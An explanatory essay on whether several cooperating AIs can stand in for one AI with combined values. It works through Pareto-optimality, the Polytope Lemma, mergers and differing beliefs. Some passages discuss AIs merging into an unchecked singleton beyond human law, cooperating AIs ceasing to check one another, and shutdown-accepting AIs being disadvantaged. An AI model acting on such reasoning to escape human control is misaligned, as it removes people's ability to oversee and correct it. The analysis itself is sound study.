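# Can several AIs with compatible values replace one AI with combined values?

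## What does it mean to replace one aligned AI with several compatible ones?

AI alignment is the work of building AI systems that reliably pursue what people want. People want different things, so aligning a very capable AI with a whole population requires deciding how to weigh conflicting wishes. One option is to build a single system whose goals combine everybody's. Another is to give each group an AI that pursues that group's goals, and to rely on the AIs to reach agreements with one another. Some writers on AI hold that the two arrangements would have much the same result, because several AIs that cooperated well enough would act like one AI pursuing a weighted mixture of their values. If they are right, people may not need to agree on shared goals for one system, and the work shifts to making AIs compatible with each other.

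Suppose two towns share a river valley. One wants orchards, and the other values the valley's wetlands. Each town could put its land purchases and water management in the hands of an AI that serves only that town. The two AIs would then have to deal with each other, since any water one diverts is lost to the other. Alternatively, the towns could jointly instruct one AI to serve them both. Each town scores four plans for the valley from 0 to 10. The last two columns of the table average the towns' scores, first with equal weights and then with nine-tenths of the weight on the orchard town.

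| Plan | Orchard town | Wetland town | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchards everywhere | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Wetlands everywhere | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| A fence down the middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Orchards on the slopes, wetlands on the flood plain | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

### The terms

Each town's column is a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a numerical score such that an agent prefers the gamble with the higher *expected utility*. Expected utility is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For the orchard town, a gamble with a 70% chance of orchards everywhere and a 30% chance of wetlands everywhere has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The town would therefore prefer the gamble to the fence (a certain 5), but prefer the slopes plan (a certain 8) to the gamble.

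Not every agent has a utility function. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book on the mathematical design of safe AI, observes that a utility function can represent preferences that are complete (the agent can rank any two outcomes, allowing ties) and transitive (if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). Ranking gambles by expected utility requires further conditions. Real people's preferences often fail both of Hibbard's conditions, and the people in a town disagree with each other, so "what the orchard town wants" is already an idealisation.

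An AI is *aligned* when it reliably pursues what a stated person or group wants or values. Its *principal* is the person or group it acts for. The orchard town's AI may be perfectly aligned with the town and still threaten the wetlands, so calling an AI aligned means little unless we say with whom. Developers commonly fine-tune current language models on the judgments of human raters, and a model can fit those judgments well but serve its stakeholders, meaning everyone it will affect, badly. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) contrasts these two groups and asks who the raters are. Earlier projects had recruited many of them through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. The paper also notes that some stakeholders, such as small children and animals, may need other people to speak for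 them.

*Combined values* are one set of priorities built from several people's or systems' values, usually as a weighted sum of utility functions. The *weights* determine how much each party's utility counts. With equal weights, a single AI serving both towns picks the slopes plan, which averages 8. Once the orchard town's weight passes 0.8, the same AI plants orchards everywhere. The 0-to-10 scale also matters, because doubling every score in one town's column has the same effect as doubling that town's weight. The weights therefore have no definite meaning until someone fixes the scales.

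*Value compatibility* is the degree to which different value systems can all be well satisfied in the same world. The two towns are fairly compatible, since one plan gives each 8 out of 10. If the wetland people objected to any orchard in the valley, they and the fruit growers would be nearly incompatible, however well they negotiated. Compatibility also depends on the world. A run of dry years could make the towns less compatible without changing their values, by leaving too little water for both the slopes and the flood plain.

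An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* when nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. The fence is not Pareto-optimal, because both towns do better under the slopes plan. Putting orchards everywhere is Pareto-optimal because any change would make the orchard town worse off, even though the wetland town gets nothing. So a plan can avoid waste in this sense and still be grossly unfair.

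### Two claims that are easy to run together

The *equivalence claim* is the factual claim that several well-cooperating AIs behave like one AI with combined values. It looks plausible in the valley example. Two competent negotiators would not settle for the fence when both of their towns prefer the slopes plan, and a single AI with equal weights would also choose the slopes plan, so someone who saw only the finished valley could not tell which arrangement had produced it. The general argument relies on Pareto-optimality. Under certain assumptions, any outcome that cannot be jointly improved also maximizes some weighted sum of the AIs' values.

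Hibbard describes a more literal way to reach the same result. AIs serving different interests may calculate that open competition endangers the people they serve. They may then pool their models of the environment and negotiate a common utility function, much as people negotiate in politics and trade. Hibbard presents this as a possibility and doesn't argue that it would happen.

The *substitution claim* is the practical conclusion that compatible AIs would serve as well as one AI aligned with everybody. This doesn't follow from the equivalence claim. Even if that claim is entirely true, it implies only that the AIs act on *some* combined values, and those values may be bad. For example, a weighted sum with 0.9 on the orchard town is mathematically valid, but an AI that maximised it would drain the wetlands. If the orchard growers also took pleasure in their neighbours' losses, the sum would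 include that pleasure too.

Combined values can also leave people out. A fishing village downstream, for example, might have no AI and no part in the negotiations. The two towns' AIs would still agree on the slopes plan, which both towns score at 8, even though the orchards and wetlands together would use up the river. A single AI with the two towns' combined values would do the same, but an AI aligned with everyone on the river would leave some water for the village.

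Hibbard's formula for a privately owned AI makes the range of possibilities plain. The system maximises

U = Σ c(d) · u_d, summed over every person d in a set D,

where u_d is that person's utility and the weights c(d) add up to 1. The owners may restrict D to themselves and set each weight in proportion to shares held. In the extreme case D contains one person, whose weight is 1. Hibbard expects unequal weights to produce extreme inequality. For a public system he prefers to put every human being in D, with equal weights, after passing each person's score through a function that makes gains to the least satisfied count for more. All these versions except the one-person case combine several people's values, and a group of cooperating AIs might resemble any of them. To get from the equivalence claim to the substitution claim, one needs a separate reason to expect a version with everybody in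 it, on tolerable terms.

### One system or many

Hibbard calls the choice between one very powerful AI and several "a real dilemma". Interactions among several such systems would be hard to predict, so we couldn't be confident that they would help people rather than harm them, and competition between them could end very badly for at least some of the people involved. A single system would have no rivals to fight, but it would hold absolute power over humanity, and whoever could steer it would face great temptation. Hibbard cites psychological experiments in which people with social power sought less information about others and stereotyped them more readily. He also thinks a bad decision in developing AI would probably be impossible to correct, unlike most bad political decisions.

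Hibbard leans towards a single system in his own design, although he calls it collectivist and intrusive and admits that it goes against his somewhat libertarian instincts. He prefers it because private AIs for separate owners would have conflicting goals and would compete. He does consider a safeguard for private AIs: each could estimate the utility of every human being, owner or not, and designers could forbid any action that lowered anyone's utility too far. The fishing village would then have some protection without an AI of its own. But somebody would have to enforce the rule on every system at once, including systems whose owners had reason to evade it, and Hibbard expects that to be difficult.

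Conitzer and colleagues suggest that it may make sense to build more than one AI, for the same reason that a group voting on where to have dinner might split up. If people disagree sharply, each party can go to the restaurant it likes instead of making a minority go somewhere it really does not want to go. The groups might be chosen in advance, with each country training a system on its own citizens' feedback. Or developers might collect the feedback first and then form groups from the pattern of opinions, which need not follow borders. A group that finds an existing system unsatisfactory might also pool its resources and build another. Being able to leave is a real advantage of having several AIs, since people dissatisfied with a single system would have no alternative.

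Conitzer and colleagues point out three limits of the restaurant comparison. Splitting may divide people unnecessarily. It may also not be feasible where institutions are indivisible. If the US federal government adopted two systems for its citizens, they write, that would be tantamount to splitting the country in two. Finally, unlike diners at different restaurants, AIs may have to interact, and those with different goals may come into conflict. The towns in the valley are in this position, because what one AI does with the river changes what is left for the other. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that it might be best to avoid having several AIs with competing goals, or at least to design them so that conflict is less likely. Value compatibility would have to achieve something close to the second option.

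A further argument for several systems is that they can check one another. If the orchard town's AI begins to cheat, or its designers have made a mistake, the wetland town's AI has both the motive and the means to resist. This is hard to reconcile with the equivalence claim, because two AIs that really acted as one would no longer restrain each other. Anyone outside their agreement would face something like the single unchecked system that having several AIs was supposed to avoid. Any remaining check would have to come from each AI's ability to withdraw from the agreement, which would also leave it able to fight the other. The case for compatible AIs therefore requires them to cooperate closely enough to keep the peace without becoming a bloc, and it is far from obvious that such an arrangement is stable.

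Having several AIs also doesn't remove the problem of combining values. The orchard town includes a birdwatcher, and if she shares the town's AI, it serves a weighted mixture of values in which hers count for very little. Splitting a population into groups reduces the disagreement within each system, sometimes greatly, but the disagreement between groups then has to be handled between their systems. Only giving each person their own AI would eliminate disagreement within systems, and that would leave billions of systems to reconcile.

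### How many developers there are

The question is practical because several organisations already build AI at or near the frontier, though how many depends on where one draws the line. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post from late November, calls the frontier a two-horse race, with Anthropic and OpenAI level on model score. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) adds Google to make three big US laboratories, and reports that all three released flagship models within ten days that month. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi news report, also includes Meta and counts 44 major models from the four companies between January and mid-November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta.

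No AI model has stayed in front for long lately. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 more models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. That figure overstates the rivalry somewhat, because it counts models rather than companies (OpenAI's o1 took over from OpenAI's o1-mini) and because some of the leads were within the margin of error. In a later chart of the same index, Globaia counts 12 changes of lead between laboratories since GPT-4. On a separate index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

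The number of AI systems to consider rises quickly if we include those a few months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. By its index, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain, have lagged the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. A few developers can therefore supply near-frontier AI to many more principals, each free to give it different instructions.

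Hibbard had already warned that even if a single system were better, it might be hard to enforce among competing corporations and nations, and that those just becoming able to build such an AI might cut corners on its ethics to get one. A single AI for everybody would now require either an agreement among these rivals or a lead much longer than seven weeks.

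## Why might several cooperating AIs amount to one AI with combined values?

Even if rival developers never agree to build one AI for everybody, their separate AIs might later choose to combine. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, gave an early version of this argument in *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a post to the futurist mailing list SL4. Dai began with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on *agency costs*, the losses a firm suffers when the people running it pursue their own interests.

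Dai thought that merging would suit AIs much better than it suits corporations. In a *merger*, two AIs build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and they transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI has no private interests, so it creates no lasting agency costs. The original AIs only have to check, while building it, that it will pursue the agreed function, which Dai considered much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. AIs that trade instead of merging still face transaction costs on each deal. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a *singleton*, a single agent in overall control, which would maximise a weighted average of all their utility functions.

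The same post describes a variant for minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. Each could adopt the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. They would remain separate systems with identical aims. Dai suspected that this process might not produce a singleton, because once only two such groups were left, there would be no third party.

The comparison makes merging look somewhat better than it is. Merging AIs also have to bargain, and they do it only once, over everything they own. An AI that gets a poor deal can't refuse the next one, as a trader could, because it has already handed over its assets. Two months later, Dai (2008) qualified his own proposal in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, writing that AIs with all-or-nothing goals or different starting beliefs might refuse to merge into an AI of this kind.

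By 2019 Dai thought AIs would probably coordinate more easily than humans and on a larger scale. They might do so by merging, for example. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he concluded that AIs that could merge would not need human laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not count on those laws for protection. He also concluded that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change how it works might be unable to merge with one that does not, which would put it at a disadvantage if merging helps AIs compete.

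A more compact version of the argument had appeared about ten years after the SL4 post, in the comments on *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI*, a LessWrong post about how humans might fare badly even if AI progress were gradual and peaceful. One commenter suggested that two AIs of comparable strength would effectively merge even if their goals differed. They would predict how a conflict between them would end, then sign a contract that gave a similar result without the waste of fighting. If one AI were much stronger, it could simply devour the other. A second commenter credited the idea to Dai and Tim Freeman, another SL4 contributor, and set it out in five steps:

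1. Any conflict divides into bargaining, which selects one of the Pareto-optimal outcomes, and enforcement, which stops the parties from cheating.
2. Bargaining is hard. Nobody has found a fair way to choose among Pareto-optimal outcomes, and the hardest part is telling bargaining apart from extortion.
3. If the AIs can solve the bargaining problem, enforcement is easy enough for them. They might inspect each other's source code, for example, and most other methods one can think of would make the same results possible.
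4. A merger is the easiest way to picture enforcement. Two AIs build a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utility functions, and they give it everything they own. The same goes for any number of AIs.
5. Bargaining shouldn't fix the weights directly. It should fix a probability distribution over weights, from which the AIs then draw the actual weights at random.

Much of the optimism here depends on enforcement being easy, which the commenter does little to support. The weighted sum is better supported because it follows from simple geometry. The same geometry explains the odd advice to draw the weights at random.

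### Two regions and a trade

Suppose AI A wants forests and AI B wants cities, and each of two regions, north and south, can become forest or city. A scores forest at 6 in the north and 4 in the south, and B scores city at 3 in the north and 7 in the south. The last column of the table gives each plan's score for a single AI that puts weight w on A's utility and 1 − w on B's.

| Plan | A | B | Single AI with weight w on A |
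|---|---|---|---|
| Forest in both | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Forest in the north, city in the south | 6 | 7 | 7 − w |
| City in the north, forest in the south | 4 | 3 | 3 + w |
| City in both | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w |

Suppose A owns the south at first and B owns the north. If they don't interact, A plants its forest in the south and B builds its city in the north, and they score 4 and 3. If they swap regions, A scores 6 and B scores 7, so each has a reason to swap even if it doesn't care about the other's goals.

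A single AI can decide region by region. In the north it prefers forest when 6w > 3(1 − w), which means w > 1/3. In the south it prefers city when 7(1 − w) > 4w, which means w < 7/11, or about 0.64. So with a weight between 1/3 and 7/11, it chooses forest in the north and city in the south, as the two traders did. With a weight below 1/3 it builds cities everywhere, and with a weight above 7/11 it plants forests everywhere.

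The range is wide, so the swap alone doesn't determine which combined values the two AIs are pursuing. A single AI that counted B's utility almost twice as much as A's would have drawn the same map as one that counted A's utility one and a half times as much as B's. The endpoints also depend on the scale of each AI's scores, as the towns' weights did. Doubling all of A's scores would move the range to between 1/5 and 7/15.

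### The Polytope Lemma

Critch and Russell (2017) prove the general result in *Servant of Many Masters*. They consider an agent, such as a robot, a corporation or an AI system, that acts on behalf of two principals. The agent follows a *policy*, a rule for what to do at each moment given everything it has observed and done so far. Each policy gives the first principal some expected utility x and the second some expected utility y, so we can plot it as a point (x, y). Pareto-optimality here applies to policies, judged by these expected utilities.

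The key assumption is that the agent can choose between policies by lottery. Before doing anything else, it might toss a weighted coin, follow one policy with probability α and the other with probability 1 − α, and stick with the result. If the two policies have the points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the lottery has the point

(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, αy₁ + (1 − α)y₂),

which lies on the straight line between them. The set of achievable points is therefore *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points. In the forest and city example it is a four-sided figure with corners at (10, 0), (6, 7), (0, 10) and (4, 3). With more principals it becomes a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, a *polytope*, hence the name that Critch and Russell give to their result, the Polytope Lemma.

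Now take any Pareto-optimal point P. No achievable point is better than P for both principals, so the achievable set does not overlap the region above and to the right of P. Both are convex, and two convex sets that do not overlap always have a straight line between them. Here the line has to pass through P, because P touches both sets. We can write it as

w₁x + w₂y = c.

Neither weight can be negative, because the region of better points extends without limit upwards and to the right, and a line with a negative weight would eventually cut through it. We can also rescale the weights to add up to 1. Every achievable point lies on or below the line, so P maximises the weighted sum w₁x + w₂y, which proves the lemma.

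The same picture shows why the limits are 1/3 and 7/11. Along the edge from (0, 10) to (6, 7), B loses 3 units while A gains 6. An AI is indifferent between the two ends only if it gives B's utility twice the weight of A's, which makes A's weight 1/3. Along the edge from (6, 7) to (10, 0), B loses 7 while A gains 4, so the AI is indifferent only if A's weight is 7/11. At the corner where these edges meet, the line can tilt to any angle between those of the two edges without entering the achievable set.

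The lemma holds because lotteries rule out compromises that no weighted sum would select. Suppose the two towns in the valley can't have their best plan, with orchards on the slopes and wetlands on the flood plain, and the fence scores only 4 for each town. Neither of the two extreme plans that remain is better for both towns than the fence. But no weighted sum selects the fence, because it scores 4 whatever the weights are, and one of the extreme plans always scores at least 5. If the towns can toss a coin between the extremes, each has an expected score of 5, and the fence is no longer Pareto-optimal. A town might not really stake its whole valley on a coin toss, but anyone who assigns it a utility function has already assumed that it would for the right odds.

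Critch and Russell state the lemma in both directions: a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximises some weighted sum with weights of zero or more. But a policy that maximises such a sum may not be Pareto-optimal if one weight is zero. Suppose there is also a desert that A does not care about and B would like to build on. An AI with all its weight on A is indifferent to the desert and may leave it empty, although a city there would help B at no cost to A. If we require every weight to be above zero, any policy that maximises the sum is Pareto-optimal. The other direction still holds under this requirement, because in a set with flat edges every Pareto-optimal point maximises some sum with positive weights.

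To apply the lemma to two AIs, we have to treat their joint plan as the policy. They also need a shared lottery. If each tosses its own coin, both or neither may take a region, and the achievable set need not be convex. The two AIs may also be unable or unwilling to tell each other all they know. They might then do as well as possible with what they share and still fall short of one AI with their pooled knowledge. Dai counted this loss among the drawbacks of trade.

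Critch and Russell measure each principal's expected utility by that principal's own beliefs. They show that when these beliefs differ, a Pareto-optimal agent must shift its priorities as evidence comes in. An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives weights that stay fixed over time, but it assumes shared beliefs.

The fifth step in the LessWrong thread deals with a different problem, where no choice of weights makes a merged AI insist on an even split. Suppose two AIs have to divide a dollar and each values every cent equally. The Pareto-optimal points then form a straight line. A merged AI with unequal weights gives the whole dollar to the party with the larger weight, and one with equal weights is indifferent among all the splits. The commenter's remedy is to agree on odds first and draw the weights afterwards, so that each party expects 50 cents on average. This satisfies the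 mathematics, but the "AI with combined values" may end up serving only the party that won the draw.

### The economic parallel

Economists reached a similar result about markets. In a *competitive equilibrium*, everybody buys and sells at the same prices, nobody is large enough to influence those prices, and supply equals demand for every good. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that, under standard assumptions, such an equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of the participants' utilities. Each participant looks after their own purchases and takes account of everyone else only through prices, without trying to maximise that sum.

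Negishi assumes that an extra unit of a good adds no more to a person's utility than the unit before it did. With divisible goods, this makes the set of achievable utilities convex without lotteries. The theorem also implies that each participant's weight is inversely proportional to the utility they would get from one more unit of money.

We can check this on the two regions by letting the AIs trade land by the acre. Suppose each whole region costs 1 unit of money. A sells the south and spends the proceeds on the north, B does the reverse, and the market clears. One more unit would be worth 6 to A, which would spend it on northern land, and 7 to B, which would spend it on southern land. Each AI's weight is inversely proportional to this value, so the weights are in the ratio of 1/6 to 1/7, and A's weight is 7/13, or about 0.54. This is within the range from 1/3 to 7/11, so a single AI that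 gave A's values this weight would choose the same plan as the market.

The weights a market produces depend on what each participant owns at the start. If A had owned both regions from the start, B would have had nothing to sell, and the equilibrium would be forest everywhere. That outcome also maximises a weighted sum, but with a weight of at least 7/11 on A.

Negishi's theorem doesn't carry over directly to a handful of powerful AIs. Its standard assumptions are that participants take prices as given, whereas two negotiators can each try to move the price, and that there are no side effects, such as the harm one town's orchards do to its neighbour's wetlands. The parallel is still useful because it shows that equivalence doesn't require merger. Participants in a market keep their own property and aims, yet the result can match what a single agent with combined values would choose.

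### Why everyone needs the same weights

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* considers cooperation between civilisations in a universe so large that they can never communicate or affect each other, though some of them care about what happens in the others' regions. Civilisations that reason in similar ways will tend to make similar choices. If one of them promotes the others' values, it therefore has some evidence that they are promoting its own.

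A game that Oesterheld adapts from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter shows how a common goal can produce cooperation. Twenty people each choose, without consulting the others, whether to add $2 to everyone else's balance or $5 to their own. If each person wants to maximise their own balance, they all take the $5, whatever the others do, and get $5 each. If each wants to maximise the sum of all twenty balances, they all give the $2, because that adds 19 × $2 = $38 to the total instead of $5, and they get $38 each.

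Oesterheld argues that to obtain the full gains from trade, everyone should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of the collaborators' utility functions. It isn't enough for each party to give the others some weight. Suppose two AIs, X and Y, both serve Alice and Bob, but X counts Alice's utility double and Y counts Bob's double. X has an option that would give Bob 1.5 units of utility and take 1 unit from Alice. X rejects it because it counts Alice's loss as 2. Y has an option that would give Alice 1.5 units and take 1 unit from Bob, and rejects it because it counts Bob's loss as 2. If they had taken both options, Alice and Bob would each have gained half a unit. Two AIs that both weighted Alice and Bob equally would have done so.

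The reasoning about distant civilisations is speculative, and Oesterheld himself thinks it has few implications for dealings between agents on Earth. The point about common weights doesn't depend on that reasoning, because it concerns what an efficient outcome looks like, not how the parties reach one.

It also strengthens Dai's case for merger. AIs that strike many small bargains may handle each one well and still do badly overall. If they weight Alice's utility at twice Bob's in one deal and at half Bob's in the next, they are in the same position as X and Y. A merged AI avoids this because it uses one set of weights for all its decisions. Separate AIs could do as well, but they would have to bargain over everything at once or keep reopening old deals to trade concessions in one for concessions in another.

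### Are two AIs that communicate already one?

The commenter on *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* who first suggested that comparable AIs would merge later argued that two AIs that can communicate are already indistinguishable from one AI with a different utility function. The commenter's reasoning was that for any AIs A and B that would together choose a strategy S, some single AI, M(A,B), would also choose S. On this view, an actual merger changes nothing important, and there is no meaningful way to count AIs.

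It is easy to prove that M(A,B) exists, because we can design it after the fact. Whatever strategy S the two AIs follow together, we can set M(A,B)'s utility to 1 if the world follows S and 0 otherwise, and M(A,B) will then choose S. But the same method works for two AIs at war, or for two chess players each trying to beat the other, whose combined agent would want exactly the moves they make. Because the description fits conflict as well as cooperation, it gives no reason to expect either. It also has no predictive value, since we can write down the utility function only once we know what the pair will do.

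The commenter claimed more specifically that a pair of superintelligent AIs would act as though its utility function were a combination of the two original ones. This would be false of A and B in the forest and city example if they never made their swap, so that A kept the south and B the north. A single AI with weight w on A would score this plan at 3 + w and the swap at 7 − w. It would prefer the plan without the swap only if w were greater than 2, and a weight cannot exceed 1, so no combination of the two utility functions explains the failure to trade. A and B could fail to trade even while communicating, because each might hold out for a better offer or doubt that the other would keep its word. Communication may help them reach an efficient agreement, but they resemble one AI with combined values only if they reach it.

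*AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) suggests, more modestly, that if many AIs with general intelligence cooperate, they will be able to do more than any one of them could, and it might then be useful to think of the group as one such AI. Ngo compares this to how humanity might look to chimpanzees. The suggestion concerns what a group can do, and it doesn't require the members to share weights. Humanity is far more capable than any person in it, but nobody could easily write down the utility function it maximises.

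Looking at several decisions together is a stricter test. Suppose that A and B have swapped regions and then find a third region in the west, which A scores at 5 as forest and B at 2 as city. Every weight w that fits the swap is at least 1/3, and an AI with such a weight would plant forest in the west, because 5w exceeds 2(1 − w) whenever w is above 2/7. If B gets there first and builds a city, the totals are 6 for A and 9 for B, and no fixed weight fits both the swap and the city. Both AIs could also have done better in expectation if B had given up the west in return for a three-in-four chance of taking back the north, which would have raised A's expected total to 6.5 and B's to 9.25.

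## Where does the equivalence break down?

In the forest and city example, each AI gained something from every piece of land it received. But some goals are worth nothing until they are mostly complete. Dai used two such goals to show that rational AIs may refuse to merge into another rational AI.

### All-or-nothing goals

In Dai's example, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into staples. Each scores 1 if its product takes up at least 60% of the accessible universe, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a war that ruins them or if each converts half the universe, so they still have something to gain from an agreement.

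Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI build a successor that gives both scores equal weight, and that an all-out paperclip project has a 95% chance of success and an all-out staple project 94%. The successor compares 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 with 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47 and makes paperclips. If the staple AI knows these probabilities in advance, it will refuse to hand over its assets. Dai writes that it should agree only if the merger leaves it with a chance of success close to 50%. That figure suits two AIs of equal strength. A weaker AI that expected a 30% chance of winning a war might accept any merger that gave it better odds.

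The best reply is to choose the weights by lottery, as with the divided dollar. Both AIs give up their power and flip a coin they both trust, and the successor pursues only the winner's goal. A fair coin gives the paperclip AI a 47.5% chance of success and the staple AI a 47% chance, and both may prefer these odds to a war.

The toss has to come before the successor takes control, because the successor would have no reason to hold it. If prize A has utility u and prize B has utility v, an expected-utility maximiser values a lottery that yields A with probability p at

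pu + (1 − p)v,

which can never exceed the larger of u and v. So the agent may be indifferent between the lottery and its prizes, but it never strictly prefers the lottery to both of them. In the example, the successor values a fair toss at 0.4725. It can get 0.475 by skipping the toss and making paperclips.

Different weights don't solve this. With a weight of about 0.4974 on paperclips, the successor is indifferent between the two projects and the toss, but the slightest news about either project will make it prefer one of them. If we made the successor value fairness, so that it preferred staples after a fair toss to staples without one, it would no longer be maximising a weighted sum of the original AIs' utilities, because neither of them cares about fairness.

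As with the dollar, the successor serves only the winner of the toss. This is consistent with the Polytope Lemma, because the toss maximises a weighted sum at the one weight where all the options tie. But because they tie, the lemma is of very little help in predicting what the AIs will do.

Some conflicts over resources can be settled without a lottery. Suppose each AI's score is instead the square root of its share of the universe, so each further gain is worth less than the one before. A successor that weights the two AIs' scores equally then gives each AI half the universe, for a score of about 0.71 each. A coin toss for the whole universe would give each an expected score of only 0.5. Merging is much easier for AIs with such goals than for AIs that need most of the universe before they score anything.

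### Different beliefs

In Dai's other example, two AIs that want the same thing find an alien safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils (units of utility) and the best alternative use of $1 at 2 utils. Each is 90% confident that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they started from different *priors*, the probabilities an agent assigns before seeing the evidence.

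If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils, which beats the 2 utils it could get elsewhere. If they merge into an AI that averages their priors, the merged AI gives each guess a probability of 0.45. It expects only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 utils from an attempt, so it leaves the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

The merged AI may well be making the better decision. At most one of the guesses is right, so the separate AIs will spend money worth 4 utils to obtain contents worth 3. But each AI has to judge the merger by its own beliefs, which imply that it would lose 0.7 utils. Dai concluded that standard decision theory suits individuals, but AIs may need to represent the beliefs and interests of groups. He also concluded that we may need a broader definition of rationality.

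Critch and Russell avoid the problem by not averaging the beliefs at all. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

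If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Alternatively, it could give the whole cake, worth 30 to either of them, to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot that adds up their utilities with fixed weights after looking at the cake can't carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice everything scores 30r, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r). Whatever the colour, the robot gives the cake to Bob when r is below 1/3, splits it when r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it to Alice when r is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could let the colour decide between them, but Critch and Russell find that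 one of the two people still does worse than under the bet.

Their theorem describes what the robot must do instead. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it chooses at every step the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂ · E₂[U₂].

Here P₁ is the probability Alice's prior assigned to everything the robot has observed, given the actions it took. E₁[U₁] is Alice's expected utility from now on, according to her updated beliefs. P₂ and E₂[U₂] are the same quantities for Bob. So the robot judges what is good for each person by that person's beliefs, and multiplies each person's weight by how well they predicted the observations.

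Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice gave red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9 to 1. The last two columns of the table compare the robot's scores with and without this change.

| Decision after a red cake | Alice | Bob | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
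| Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 | 15 | 3 |

Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Critch, sums up the theorem: such an agent can be Pareto-optimal only if it favours the preferences of whoever's beliefs were more accurate. But the shift in weights need not change any decision. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, a red cake would raise Alice's weight only to 0.6, and the robot would still split the cake. Both would want this, because each would value the bet at 0.6 × 30 = 18, less than the 20 they get from splitting.

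The shift can become drastic over time. If Alice and Bob each held the same opinions as before about ten cakes, treating each cake as independent, and all ten turned out red, the ratio of their weights would reach 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Bob would have agreed to this beforehand because he expected to gain. But the robot would then almost completely ignore him for the rest of its existence because he was wrong about cakes, even though his interests were no less important. A group of people with badly mistaken beliefs could lose its share of a powerful AI in the same way.

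*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, suggests two ways to interpret the changing weights. One is that the machine settles bets. If Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't, she should ask for more weight if they appear and offer Bob more weight if they don't. If such a bet would please them both, the policy is not yet Pareto-optimal.

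The other interpretation treats the weights as beliefs. A single agent thinks a hidden coin toss has settled whether the world works as Alice expects and her utility function is the right one to pursue, or the world works as Bob expects and his is. As the agent learns how the world works, it also changes its mind about what to pursue. Critch admits that this mixes up facts and values in a way that many would call an error. One expected-utility maximiser can still replace the pair, but we can no longer describe it by first combining their values and then separately giving it the most accurate beliefs available.

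How much this matters for advanced AIs depends on why they disagree. If Alice and Bob disagree only because Bob has seen something Alice hasn't, Critch expects her to want his information, and she might give up some weight to get it. AIs that can exchange data easily could resolve many such disagreements. But differences in priors would remain, and AIs that different companies trained differently might well have different priors.

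### Choosing a whole plan in advance

Dai, who devised *updateless decision theory*, has suggested that it may escape the problem of different beliefs. An agent that follows this theory chooses the best overall plan covering every observation it might make, then acts on that plan instead of updating its beliefs and then deciding what to do. It has to rank complete plans, but this ranking need not divide neatly into beliefs and values.

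The cake example shows why this might help. If the robot compares whole plans before it looks, counting Alice's and Bob's expectations equally, the bet scores 0.5 × 27 + 0.5 × 27 = 27 and always splitting scores 20. The robot chooses the bet and never has to change the weights, because the comparison already gives more weight to Alice's interests if the cake is red and to Bob's if it is green.

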